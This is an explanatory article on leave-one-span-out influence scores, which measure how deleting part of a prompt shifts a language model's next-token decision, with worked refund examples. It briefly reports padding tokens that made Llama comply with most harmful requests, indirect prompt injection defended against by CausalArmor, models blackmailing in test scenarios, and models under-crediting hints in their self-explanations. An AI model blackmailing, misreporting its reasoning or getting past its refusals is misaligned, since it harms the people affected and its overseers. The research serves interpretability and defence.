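# Leave-one-span-out influence scores: measuring how much one part of a prompt shifts a language model's decision

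## What the score measures and how it is defined

A leave-one-span-out influence score measures how much one part of a language model's input changes what the model is likely to output next. A researcher runs the model on the whole input, runs it again with that part deleted, and calculates how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The score is near zero when the deletion barely changes the prediction and high when the prediction depends heavily on the deleted part.

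People want such a number because the inputs to language models have become long and mixed. A customer service assistant may receive its operator's instructions, a policy document, the customer's message and the result of a database lookup together. If it refuses the customer's request, its developers may want to know which of those pieces was decisive. The model's own explanation is poor evidence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. In the cases where the suggestion changed the answer, nine of the eleven models credited it only 1% to 31% of the time. The researchers found those cases by removing the suggestion and having the model answer again, and an influence score is based on the same step.

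### From an input to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. One run of the model over an input is called a forward pass.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to one, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows this on a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

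Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two options, the probabilities depend on a single difference, the margin m, which is the logit of the first option minus the logit of the second. The probability of the first option is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88.

To produce text, a program picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Many of a model's decisions therefore depend on a single next-token prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model classifies opinions. The context ends with a question about the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", and the user compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The decision token is the output position at which the model commits to one option.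 It might hold a yes or a no, or the name of the tool that a software agent is about to use.

### The formula and the procedure

A span is a contiguous segment of the input that the researcher treats as one unit, such as a sentence, a document, a message or a tool result. The full context, C, is the whole input. The ablated context is the same input with one span, s, removed or replaced and everything else held fixed. If z stands for the list of logits at the decision token, the score is:

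influence of s = JSD( softmax(z(C)/T), softmax(z(C without s)/T) )

T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax; values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of P and Q from M, where M is the token-by-token average of P and Q. The KL divergence of P from M is the sum over all tokens of P × log₂(P/M). The JSD is 0 bits when P and Q are identical and 1 bit when no token has nonzero probability under both.

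The whole measurement takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the full context and record the logits at the decision token.
2. Remove the span from the input and leave the rest exactly as it was.
3. Run the model on this ablated context and record the logits at the same decision token.
4. Divide both sets of logits by T and apply the softmax to each.
5. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

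To score the next span, the researcher puts the previous one back and repeats from step 2. Each span's score uses the same full context for comparison, so an input of n spans needs n + 1 forward passes.

### An invented example: the refund

Suppose a shop's AI assistant must approve or refuse a customer's refund, and "approve" and "refuse" are the only tokens with non-negligible probability at the decision token. Its input includes a company rule against large refunds (span A) and the customer's receipt (span B). With the full context, the margin for "approve" is 2.

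| Input | Margin for "approve" | Probability of "approve" | Influence score at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 2 | 0.88 | – |
| Without span A, the rule | 6 | 0.998 | 0.055 bits |
| Without span B, the receipt | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.067 bits |

The two distributions for the receipt are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.62, 0.38), and their average is (0.75, 0.25). Their KL divergences from that average are 0.075 and 0.059 bits, and the receipt's score is the mean of the two, 0.067 bits.

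"Approve" is the likelier option in all three runs, but each deletion still produces a nonzero score. The scores are unsigned, so only the margins show that the rule was pulling the assistant towards refusal and the receipt towards approval. The receipt has the higher score even though removing it moved the margin by 1.5, while removing the rule moved it by 4. This is because removing the rule raised the probability of "approve", which started at 0.88 and could rise by at most 0.12. The size of this effect depends on T.

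### Influence is not support, and it is not training

Researchers use the word "attribution" for several different things, and the influence score measures only one of them, contributive attribution. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction that most later authors follow. A corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source led the model to produce it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, an astronomy fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the model ever processed the sheet.

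Worledge and colleagues defined the contributive kind with training documents in mind. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to the prompt, and its example shows how much the two notions can differ. If a model misreads a sentence in its context and outputs something false, a search for supporting passages finds nothing, because no passage supports the false statement. The misread sentence still led to the error, so deleting it should change the output.

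Even a word that isn't evidence for anything, such as "and", can change a model's top prediction. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the text a model had already written while working through a factual question. With the text intact, the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. Deleting one earlier "and" cut "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" unchanged, so "significant" became the top prediction.

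Support without influence is probably more common. A document that names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own* fully supports that answer, but a model that learned the fact in training would give it anyway. Zhou and colleagues count such information as non-influential. Their test samples answers instead of comparing distributions. The model answers once with the information present and four times without it. If the first answer is the one the information supports, they label the information influential when at most one of the other four answers matches it, and non-influential when at least three do. They leave it unscored when two match. In the refund example, if the assistant approves with the receipt present, this rule would label the receipt influential only about 15% of the time, because a model with a 0.62 chance of approving without it usually approves at least twice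 in four tries. The divergence reflects the drop from 0.88 to 0.62 even when the sampled answers don't change.

Finding which training data shaped the model is a separate problem. Methods for that problem estimate what a model would output if some document had been missing from its training, either by retraining or by calculations on the model's gradients. An influence score leaves the trained weights alone and edits only the input. If every span in a prompt scores close to zero, the answer may well have come from training, or from two spans that carry the same fact, since removing one leaves the other in place. Even when the answer did come from training, the score can't identify which documents were responsible.

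### Where the method comes from

Researchers were deleting parts of a model's input to measure their influence before today's language models existed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words one at a time from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that a neural network gave to the correct sentiment label. For their best network, "masterpiece" was the most important word. Some words had negative importance, meaning the network did better without them, such as "bonehead" in the favourable line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

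That measure needs a correct label, and open-ended text rarely has one. ContextCite replaced the label with the model's own response. It splits the context into sources, mostly sentences, and measures how much deleted sources mattered by the fall in the log-probability of the original response. ContextCite fits a regression to many random deletions and uses one-at-a-time deletion as a baseline, which is accurate for single sources but may take too much computation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, aimed to approximate that baseline with less computation. They define a span's score as the log-probability of the response given the full context minus its log-probability given the context without the span. In the refund example, removing the receipt lowers the log-probability of "approve" by 0.50 bits, and removing the rule raises it by 0.18 bits. The sign of the score therefore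 shows whether a span made the response more or less likely, but the score follows only that response and ignores how the remaining probability moves among the alternatives.

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ARC-JSD, a method that requires no regression. It removes one sentence of the context and feeds the model the original response token by token. At each position it computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the full next-token distributions with and without the sentence, then adds these up over the response. For a single decision, the formula is the same, but the sum has only one term.

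Two studies from 2026 use the one-position version, with very different spans. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) remove everything from one role in a conversation (the operator's system prompt, the user's messages or the assistant's earlier replies) and measure the divergence at the first token of the new reply, to detect when a user's text outweighs instructions that should take priority over it. Jiang and colleagues use single words as spans and compute a divergence between each word the model writes and each word before it.

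### The sense in which the score is counterfactual

A researcher can run the same model, with the same weights, on a prompt with and without a span, and so observe the output without the span instead of estimating it. Since the two inputs differ only by the deletion, the deletion caused the difference in the output. A doctor can't make the same comparison with a drug, because a patient can't both receive it and go without it at the same moment.

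It is hard to tell why deleting a span changed the decision, because deletion removes the span's meaning but also shortens the prompt and moves every later token to an earlier position. In *IHDec*, Liu and colleagues list prompt length, position and shifts in the model's attention as possible confounders. They call their score a diagnostic proxy for influence, not proof of a causal effect.

The score also does not show how the span acts inside the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input ablation from activation patching. Input ablation, which yields an influence score, removes some tokens, such as a hint that the answer is B, and compares the outputs. Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead. For example, the researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace part of its internal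 activity with the corresponding part from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the prediction changes. This points to the layers and token positions that carry the relevant information.

In the refund example, deleting the company rule raised the margin from 2 to 6. We would expect this increase if the model compared the size of the claim with the limit in the rule. We would equally expect it if the word "refuse" in the rule raised the logit of "refuse" regardless of the size of the claim.

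## Choosing the span and removing it from the input

To measure how much the company rule affected the refund decision, a researcher first has to decide how much text counts as the rule. It could be the word "refuse", the sentence that sets the limit, or the whole policy document. Each choice gives a different score. Deleting only "refuse" tests whether that word made the assistant more likely to refuse, while deleting the document tests how much the shop's whole policy mattered.

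### How large to make the span

The smallest span in common use is a word. Jiang and colleagues group tokens into words at spaces and punctuation marks, so a three-token word counts as one span. Word-level scores can show the influence of a single name, number or "not", but they take a lot of compute for long prompts, and deleting one word usually breaks the grammar of its sentence.

Removing a very small span may have no measurable effect. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Beyond Intermediate States* with models that receive an image as hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, each representing a small patch. Removing one token barely changed the predicted probabilities, so they removed a three-by-three square of tokens and measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also measured how much the central token mattered within its square, and combined the two numbers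 in a weighted sum. Removing one word from a long document can also have little effect if the words around it carry much the same information.

Sentences are a common compromise between tokens and paragraphs. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and split it into sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. The models' responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so splitting by sentence left about 29 times fewer units to test than splitting by token.

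Documents, messages and tool results (the text that a program such as a search engine returns to a software agent) are larger spans that match the way a developer assembles the input. The developer can act on their scores directly, for instance by dropping a document. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores at this level to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. It activates its defence only when the scores indicate that an untrusted span outweighs the user's own request. However, a high score for a tool result doesn't show which line of it was responsible.

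The largest span in use is all the text from one role. Liu and colleagues need only three ablated contexts per conversation, one for each role, but their score can't distinguish the influence of the user's latest message from that of one ten turns earlier.

Scoring a large span can also hide the influence of its parts. Suppose a customer's message has one sentence that raises the margin for "approve" by 1.5 and another that lowers it by 1.5, and that these effects add up. Starting from the margin of 2 in the refund example, deleting the first sentence gives a score of 0.067 bits, and deleting the second gives 0.023 bits. Deleting the whole message leaves the margin at 2, so the message scores zero. A low score for a document is therefore weak evidence that none of its sentences mattered.

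### Where to cut

The edges of the span need care because a cut in the wrong place changes more than the span. A tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, divides the text into short pieces and encodes each one separately. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer encodes "pipeline" as one token, but "pipe" and "line" as two if they arrive separately. Deleting the space or hyphen between two words can join them in the same way, which changes a token outside the span.

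Deleting the span's entries from the list of tokens leaves the other tokens unchanged, but it can also leave a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from ordinary text. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes how such forced boundaries can distort a model's output. The simplest solution is to cut only where the tokenizer always starts a new token. Llama's tokenizer groups the space before a word with that word, so a span should include the space before it but not the space after it. The researcher can then tokenize both versions of the prompt and check that they are identical outside the span.

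If the prompt is a conversation, the model's chat template also needs checking. A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into one text, with special markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) documents the markers for three models, and they differ. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B-it, has no system role, so the paper's Gemma conversations have no system prompt. Anyone who compares the influence of system prompts across models has to leave such a model out or put the instructions somewhere else.

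If the span includes the formatting markers, its score mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the formatting, which can be large. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a text identical to the byte and changed only the role marker around it, and this changed how often models pointed out an error in the text. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) used harmful requests to compare models trained on another model's outputs with their base versions. The trained models were less safe, especially without the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn. The effect of removing the role tags varied from model to model.

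It is therefore usually better to keep the markers and remove only the text between them. This also avoids a formatting error with templates that require user and assistant messages to alternate, such as the one printed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Deleting one user message would put two assistant messages in a row. An empty user message keeps the alternation, though it is a strange input too. The alternative is to remove the user's message together with the reply to it, and to describe the span as an exchange.

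Finally, the remaining text should still make sense. Suppose the shop's policy reads "We refuse refunds above $200. This limit does not apply to faulty goods." Deleting the first sentence leaves "this limit" referring to nothing, so the score also includes the model's response to a confusing sentence. Treating both sentences as one span avoids this.

### Deleting the text

Deleting the span shows what the model would do if the text had never been in the prompt. This is usually what people want to know, and deletion requires no access to the model's internals. Its main artefact is that every later token moves to an earlier position.

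Deleting tokens 101 to 400 from a 1,000-token prompt moves the 600 later tokens forward by 300 places, so token 401 becomes token 101. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The deletion changes this distance only for pairs on opposite sides of the cut. For example, an operator's instruction at position 50 was 950 places from the end of the prompt and is now 650 places from it.

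Deleting a long document moves any instruction before it closer to the decision, and the instruction may gain influence for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the outsized influence of low-priority messages in long conversations to recency bias, a tendency to give more weight to recent text. If they are right, the deletion both removes the document's content and strengthens whatever came before it. Deleting a single word moves the later tokens by only a place or two, so this artefact should matter much less for short spans.

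### Replacing it with other text

A researcher can keep all the positions fixed by replacing the span with other text of the same length. The score then measures how the model's decision would change if that text had been there instead, so it depends on which text the researcher chose.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, name two effects of a replacement. Deletion is the loss of the original information, and spoofing is the addition of new information that misleads the model. Replacing the company rule with a paragraph about opening hours would mostly cause deletion. Replacing it with "Staff may approve any refund" would cause a lot of spoofing, so the score would partly measure the influence of the new sentence.

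Li and Janson measured how large the spoofing effect can be for components inside a model, rather than for text. They disabled components of the small language model GPT-2 one at a time while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They compared a common way to disable a component, setting its output to zero, with setting the output to whichever constant did the least damage. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused. Neither value carries information about the sentence, so the other 89% came from zero being a misleading replacement.

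Even filler text can change what a model does. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that inserting meaningless tokens improved models' performance on reasoning tasks, and traces most of the effect to the model's first layer. One remedy is to average the scores from several replacements. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes one such technique, expected explanations, which draws the replacements from a background distribution. For a retrieved document, the researcher could draw five other documents of the same length from the same collection, which would take five forward passes per span instead of one.

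If the span is part of the model's own reasoning, the model can write better replacements. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in scenarios where models sometimes decided to blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately around them in 24.5% of cases. When the researchers sampled continuations from the model and kept those that expressed the same idea, that happened in only 11.4% of cases. Handwritten sentences also changed the final decisions much less. The model seemed to ignore or quickly override sentences that it was unlikely to have written itself. This method is harder to apply to prompts, because the model didn't write the receipt or the policy. It also has to account for later text that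 repeats the removed content.

### Replacing its tokens with padding

Padding tokens are blanks that software adds to short inputs so that it can process inputs of different lengths together. Replacing a span's tokens with padding keeps the other tokens in their original positions. Padding has no meaning, but whether it avoids the problem of choosing neutral text depends on the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore. If the mask covers the padding, the method is a form of attention blocking, which the next subsection describes. If it doesn't, the score reflects the model's response to a row of meaningless but unmasked symbols in the prompt.

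Unmasked padding can greatly change a model's output. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts for ten models. Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. Writing quality fell sharply in some older and smaller models with as few as four padding tokens, while the Gemma models were barely affected.

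In an example close to the decisions that influence scores measure, Himelstein and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a cab, and asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't reveal the answer. With no padding the model chose the grandfather, with one or two padding tokens it answered that nobody could tell, and with 16 it chose the grandson. They always put the padding at the start, so the size of the effect may differ for padding that fills a gap in the middle. Still, an influence score based on unmasked padding could easily reflect the padding more than the missing text.

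This can happen by accident. Himelstein and colleagues point out that a widely used software library treats padding as real input if the programmer forgets to supply the mask. Some software also numbers positions by counting only the unmasked tokens, so masked padding shifts the positions of later tokens just as deletion does, unless the researcher supplies the position numbers.

### Blocking attention to the span

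A language model uses attention to move information from one token to another. In each layer, the model computes a raw score between each token and every earlier token, and a softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one. The token then receives information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. To block a span, a researcher sets its raw scores to minus infinity, which makes its weights zero. The weights on the remaining tokens still add up to one.

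A researcher can keep the span in the prompt but block all later tokens from attending to it, then see what the model does. The text, its length and all the position numbers stay the same. This method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

When a researcher removes a span by blocking attention to it, the score depends on which tokens the block applies to. Suppose the policy says to refuse refunds above $200, and a later message says "The customer is claiming $350 under this policy." The word "policy" in that message may collect information from the rule in an early layer, and the final position may read that information from "policy" in a later layer. If the researcher stops only the final position from attending to the rule, this indirect route stays open, and the score will be too low.

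Blocking attention to the span must therefore apply to every later token, in every layer. Bogdan and colleagues do this, as do Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, where they train a method to predict the effects of such removals with less computation. Nothing from the span can then reach the decision, and the rest of the computation is the same as after deletion except for the position numbers. Anyone with access to the model can therefore measure the artefact caused by the position shift by comparing the results of blocking and deletion.

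Making a model skip a span leaves a gap that ordinary training text doesn't have. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this gap does no harm, and they checked the method against repeated sampling of the reasoning with and without each sentence. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 reasoning traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial because sampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects, but they are too weak to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

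### Zeroing cached keys and values

The raw attention score between two tokens is the dot product of the later token's query vector and the earlier token's key vector. A third vector, the earlier token's value, holds the information that token passes on. Models cache the keys and values of text they have already processed, so they don't have to recompute them for each new token. A researcher can set one word's cached keys and values to zero and let the model continue from there.

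Jiang and colleagues do this to suppress a word's influence, but they delete the word to detect its influence. They avoid deletion when suppressing because it would shift all the later tokens, and any improvement in the answers might come from that shift. Deletion could also turn a maths problem into a different one, and they want the model to answer the original. When detecting influence, they ask the model whether its next word would change if the marked word were deleted, so they delete the word to get a result they can compare with the model's judgement.

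Zeroing a word's key and value in the cache removes less than it seems to, for two reasons that Jiang and colleagues explain. First, a key of zero gives a raw score of zero, whereas excluding the word from attention would take a score of minus infinity. If the two other tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the zeroed word still takes 9% of the attention, and if they have scores of −2 and −1, it takes 67%. Because the word's value is also zero, its share of the attention contributes nothing, which weakens the information from the other tokens. Second, later words in the prompt have already absorbed information from the zeroed word, because the model processed the whole prompt before the researchers changed the cache.

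Despite these differences, the choice had little effect on the results. When zeroing was used for detection as well, the method selected the same word to suppress on 90.3% of the questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on a set of maths problems changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is reassuring for single words, but the test compared only the one word selected per question. The methods could still disagree about the rest of the ranking, or about a 300-token document, where deletion shifts the later text much further.

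### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues argued that when a model performs worse on such an input, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, replied that for one trained model, the change to the input is clearly what changed the output.

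Another objection is that removing a span can produce an input unlike any in the model's training. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model has learned from data, but on such inputs its output depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. Two models with the same training data could then give different scores for no meaningful reason.

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from the input of two small text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was less unlike the model's training data. Blocking attention and substituting a special mask token did best. Deleting the tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention. Training a model on inputs with missing words almost eliminated the differences between methods, but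 lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Few people who want to explain a large language model can retrain it, though. The mask token result may also not carry over to most current chat models, which, unlike BERT, were not trained on mask tokens throughout.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied models that predict the next token. They removed 10% to 50% of the tokens from sentences in film reviews. They counted a shortened sentence as out-of-distribution if the model predicted its tokens less well than those of 99% of the original sentences. They tested one version of Gemma-2b they had trained further on film reviews and another its developers had trained to follow instructions in general. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which tokens to remove.

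| Removal method | Trained on film reviews | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Substituting an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Substituting a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocking attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The general-purpose version is closer to the assistants that people use today, and special tokens look like a bad choice for it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh recommend having a second model rewrite the missing words so that the text stays fluent. They instruct that model to change the prediction, which suits their purpose of comparing methods for finding important words. But using this method to remove a span is spoofing, because the new words are chosen to support the other answer.

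A rewrite that aims only to fit the surrounding text may put the removed information back. If the customer's message mentions "my receipt for the $40 kettle", a model that fills in the missing receipt will probably write one for a $40 kettle. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) reports a causal argument that the replacement should not depend on what remains, because removing something is an intervention. A replacement drawn independently of the remaining text meets this condition but may fit that text badly. No replacement can fully avoid both problems when the surrounding text reveals what the span contained.

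The percentages in the table are probably much too high for removing whole documents, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh removed up to half the tokens from short sentences. A prompt with nine retrieved documents instead of ten is ordinary. Choosing a span that could plausibly have been absent may therefore matter more than the removal method for keeping the input natural.

### Which method to use

The best default for a document, a message or a tool result is to delete it and leave the chat markers in place. If the span is long and important text comes before it, the researcher should also run a version that keeps token positions fixed, either by blocking all attention to the span or, if the model's internals aren't accessible, by replacing the span with unrelated text of the same length. If later text refers to a sentence being removed, the researcher should usually replace the sentence instead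 of deleting it, or extend the span to include the reference. Deleting a single word is acceptable as a first pass, but a high score may reflect broken grammar. Padding is safe only with a mask, and zeroing the cache is better suited to suppressing a word than to measuring its full influence.

Each method has artefacts, so it helps to score every span with two methods that have different weaknesses and compare the rankings. Deletion and complete attention blocking differ only in position numbers, so a dangling reference such as "this limit" will distort the scores from both. Deletion and replacement make a better pair, and both work on any model whose output probabilities are available.

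Spearman's rank correlation is a convenient way to compare the span rankings from deletion and replacement. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four spans, it is 0.8 whether the top two or the bottom two trade places, so the researcher should also check whether the top spans match. If a span ranks high only under deletion, the researcher should check the remaining text for a broken reference or two joined words, which may explain the score. If it ranks high only under replacement, the new text has probably added information of its own, which the researcher can check by trying a different replacement.

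## Finding the decision token and reading its distribution

Given two versions of the prompt, one with the span and one without, the researcher has to pick a position in the output and read the model's probabilities there. If the refund assistant opens every reply with "Thank you for your message", the decision comes several tokens after the first. The first token is the same whether or not the assistant grants the refund, so every span in the prompt will score close to zero at that position.

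### Where the model commits to an option

A decision is easiest to locate when the researcher writes the question. If the prompt ends with "Should the shop approve this refund? Answer yes or no", the first token of the reply is usually the decision token. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, and an option letter is a single token however long the option is. The letter "A" can be ambiguous because it is also a word, so a model about to write "A refund is due" puts probability on "A" too. Asking for the letter alone and ending the context with "Answer:" mostly prevents this.

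An agent's choice of tool usually takes two decisions. The model first starts either a tool call or an ordinary reply. If it starts a tool call, it then writes the tool's name. The shop's policy might mainly affect whether the assistant acts at all, while the customer's message affects which tool it uses. To score the second decision, the researcher adds the opening of the tool call to both contexts and reads the distribution over the next token.

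Tool names often run to several tokens, and related tools tend to have names that start the same way. Suppose the assistant can use refund_full, refund_partial or escalate, and the tokenizer splits the first two after "refund". With the full context, "refund" has a probability of 0.9, and the next token is "_full" with probability 0.8 or "_partial" with probability 0.2. Without the customer's photo of the damage, "refund" stays at 0.9, but "_full" falls to 0.3 and "_partial" rises to 0.7. If the researcher scores only the first token, the photo's score is zero. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each name instead gives 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 with the photo, and 0.27, 0.63 and 0.10 without it, for a score of 0.17 bits.

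When a word spans several tokens, Jiang and colleagues read only the first, because the model predicts it from the preceding text alone but predicts the later ones from text that includes part of the word. This is reasonable for ordinary words, but for tool names it is safer to read the first position where the options differ.

### When the first token is formatting

Models often begin a reply with something that has no bearing on the decision, such as a line break, the asterisks that mark bold text, or the opening brace of a JSON object. If the operator requires JSON, the brace will have a probability close to 1 with or without the receipt, so the receipt's influence score there will be close to zero.

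Formatting can also give a span a high score when the decision doesn't change. Suppose the policy document uses bold text, and deleting the document lowers the probability that the reply starts with asterisks from 0.9 to 0.3. Even if the odds of approval stay the same, the policy scores 0.30 bits, more than four times the receipt's score in the refund example.

The researcher can fix this by adding the brace, the field name and the opening quotation mark to both contexts, so that the next token has to be the decision. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses this method to read the start of a program. It interrupts the model with "So the final solution is:" and adds the marker that opens a block of Python code, because the model would otherwise probably generate that marker next. The added text should not end with a space if the tokenizer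 attaches spaces to the following word, as Llama's does.

### Several tokens for one option

A model can express approval with "approve", "Approve" or "Yes", and each of these may be a separate token with and without a space in front. Deleting a span can move probability between these forms without affecting the decision, as in this invented case:

| Token | Full context | Without the span |
|---|---|---|
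| "approve" | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| "Approve" | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| "refuse" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "Refuse" | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Compared token by token, the distributions differ by 0.086 bits, which is more than the receipt's score. If the researcher first adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, both contexts give 0.88 for approval and 0.12 for refusal, and the score is zero. Pooling tokens like this can lower the Jensen-Shannon divergence but never raise it. The difference between the two scores is the span's influence on wording alone.

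The researcher should add probabilities, not logits. Two forms with a logit of 3 each are together twice as likely as one of them, but a single token with a logit of 6 is about 20 times as likely. At any temperature other than 1, it is best to pool the probabilities first and then apply the temperature to the logarithms of the pooled values. Otherwise a high temperature favours an option just because it has many spellings.

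Some tokens could begin more than one option. If the tokenizer splits both "refuse" and "refund" after "ref", then "ref" could begin either a refusal or "refund approved". The researcher has to read one token further or put "ref" in its own category. It also helps to check the most likely tokens in both contexts before listing the forms to pool, because deleting a span may make a previously rare form common.

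### One token or the whole answer

Some outputs, such as a summary or an email, have no single decision token. The researcher can then score the whole answer, as Li and colleagues do. They feed the original response back to the model, a method called teacher forcing, and add up the divergences over its tokens.

This sum grows with the length of the answer because each token adds a divergence of zero or more, and its maximum rises by 1 bit per token. Suppose deleting the receipt gives a divergence of 0.067 bits at "approve" and an average of 0.005 bits at each token of the explanation that follows. The sum is 0.12 bits with a 10-token explanation and 0.37 bits with a 60-token one, although the decision depends on the receipt equally in both cases.

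Dividing by the number of tokens removes this growth. It does not change the ranking of spans within one prompt, because every span is scored against the same answer, so Li and colleagues can use the sum to find the most influential sentence. The division matters when comparing prompts or setting a fixed threshold for what counts as influential.

Averaging the divergence over positions can hide a strong effect at a few of them. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a model's next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning, on the same text. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Deleting a span is a different kind of change, but if its effects are similarly concentrated, most of the values in the average will be close to zero. Printing the divergence at each position makes the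 strong effects visible.

Whole-answer scores also include influence unrelated to the decision. If the reply mentions "your kettle, bought on 3 May", the model can't easily predict the date without the receipt, so the date adds a lot to the sum. The tokens after "approve" also don't reflect the chance that the model would have refused, because teacher forcing has already fixed that word. Jiang and colleagues note that a word can matter to a whole response without affecting a particular next-token prediction, and vice versa. For a decision with clear options, one well-chosen token is usually a better measure.

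### Asking for the answer early

A third method is to ask for the answer before the model would normally give it. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* stops a model at up to 16 line breaks per solution, adds a suffix of eight or nine tokens ("So the final answer is"), and reads the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between neighbouring readings. A high divergence suggests that the step between them changed the answer the model was heading towards. To learn how much that step contributed to success, the researchers have the model write alternative continuations from just before it.

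To compute an influence score this way, the researcher would add the same suffix to the full and ablated contexts and compare the two readings. The suffix puts the decision at a known position and removes most formatting problems.

The researchers tested whether the answer a model gives when interrupted resembles the one it would eventually reach. They had the model complete its reasoning 16 times from each line break and recorded how often it got the right answer. In one solution to a competition maths problem, they marked the ten places where the interrupted answer shifted most. The success rate changed by a total of 1.56 at those places, compared with 0.44 at ten places chosen by the model's uncertainty about its next token. Across eight combinations of models and benchmarks, the best method was always one that tracked shifts in the model's answer. This is good evidence for readings taken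 during the reasoning, but weaker evidence for readings from a suffix placed straight after the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning.

One token is sometimes not enough. For example, if a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the answers 204 and 207 start with the same token. For programming problems, the researchers have the model write 16 tokens after the suffix and average the divergence over those positions. They acknowledge that this adds randomness, because from the second token on, each context's distribution also depends on the text sampled in that context. The fifth token might be part of a variable name in one program and a bracket in the other. Using the same program in both contexts would remove this mismatch, but the result would then depend on the program chosen.

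### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before answering, and a span can affect the decision through that reasoning. There are two ways to handle this.

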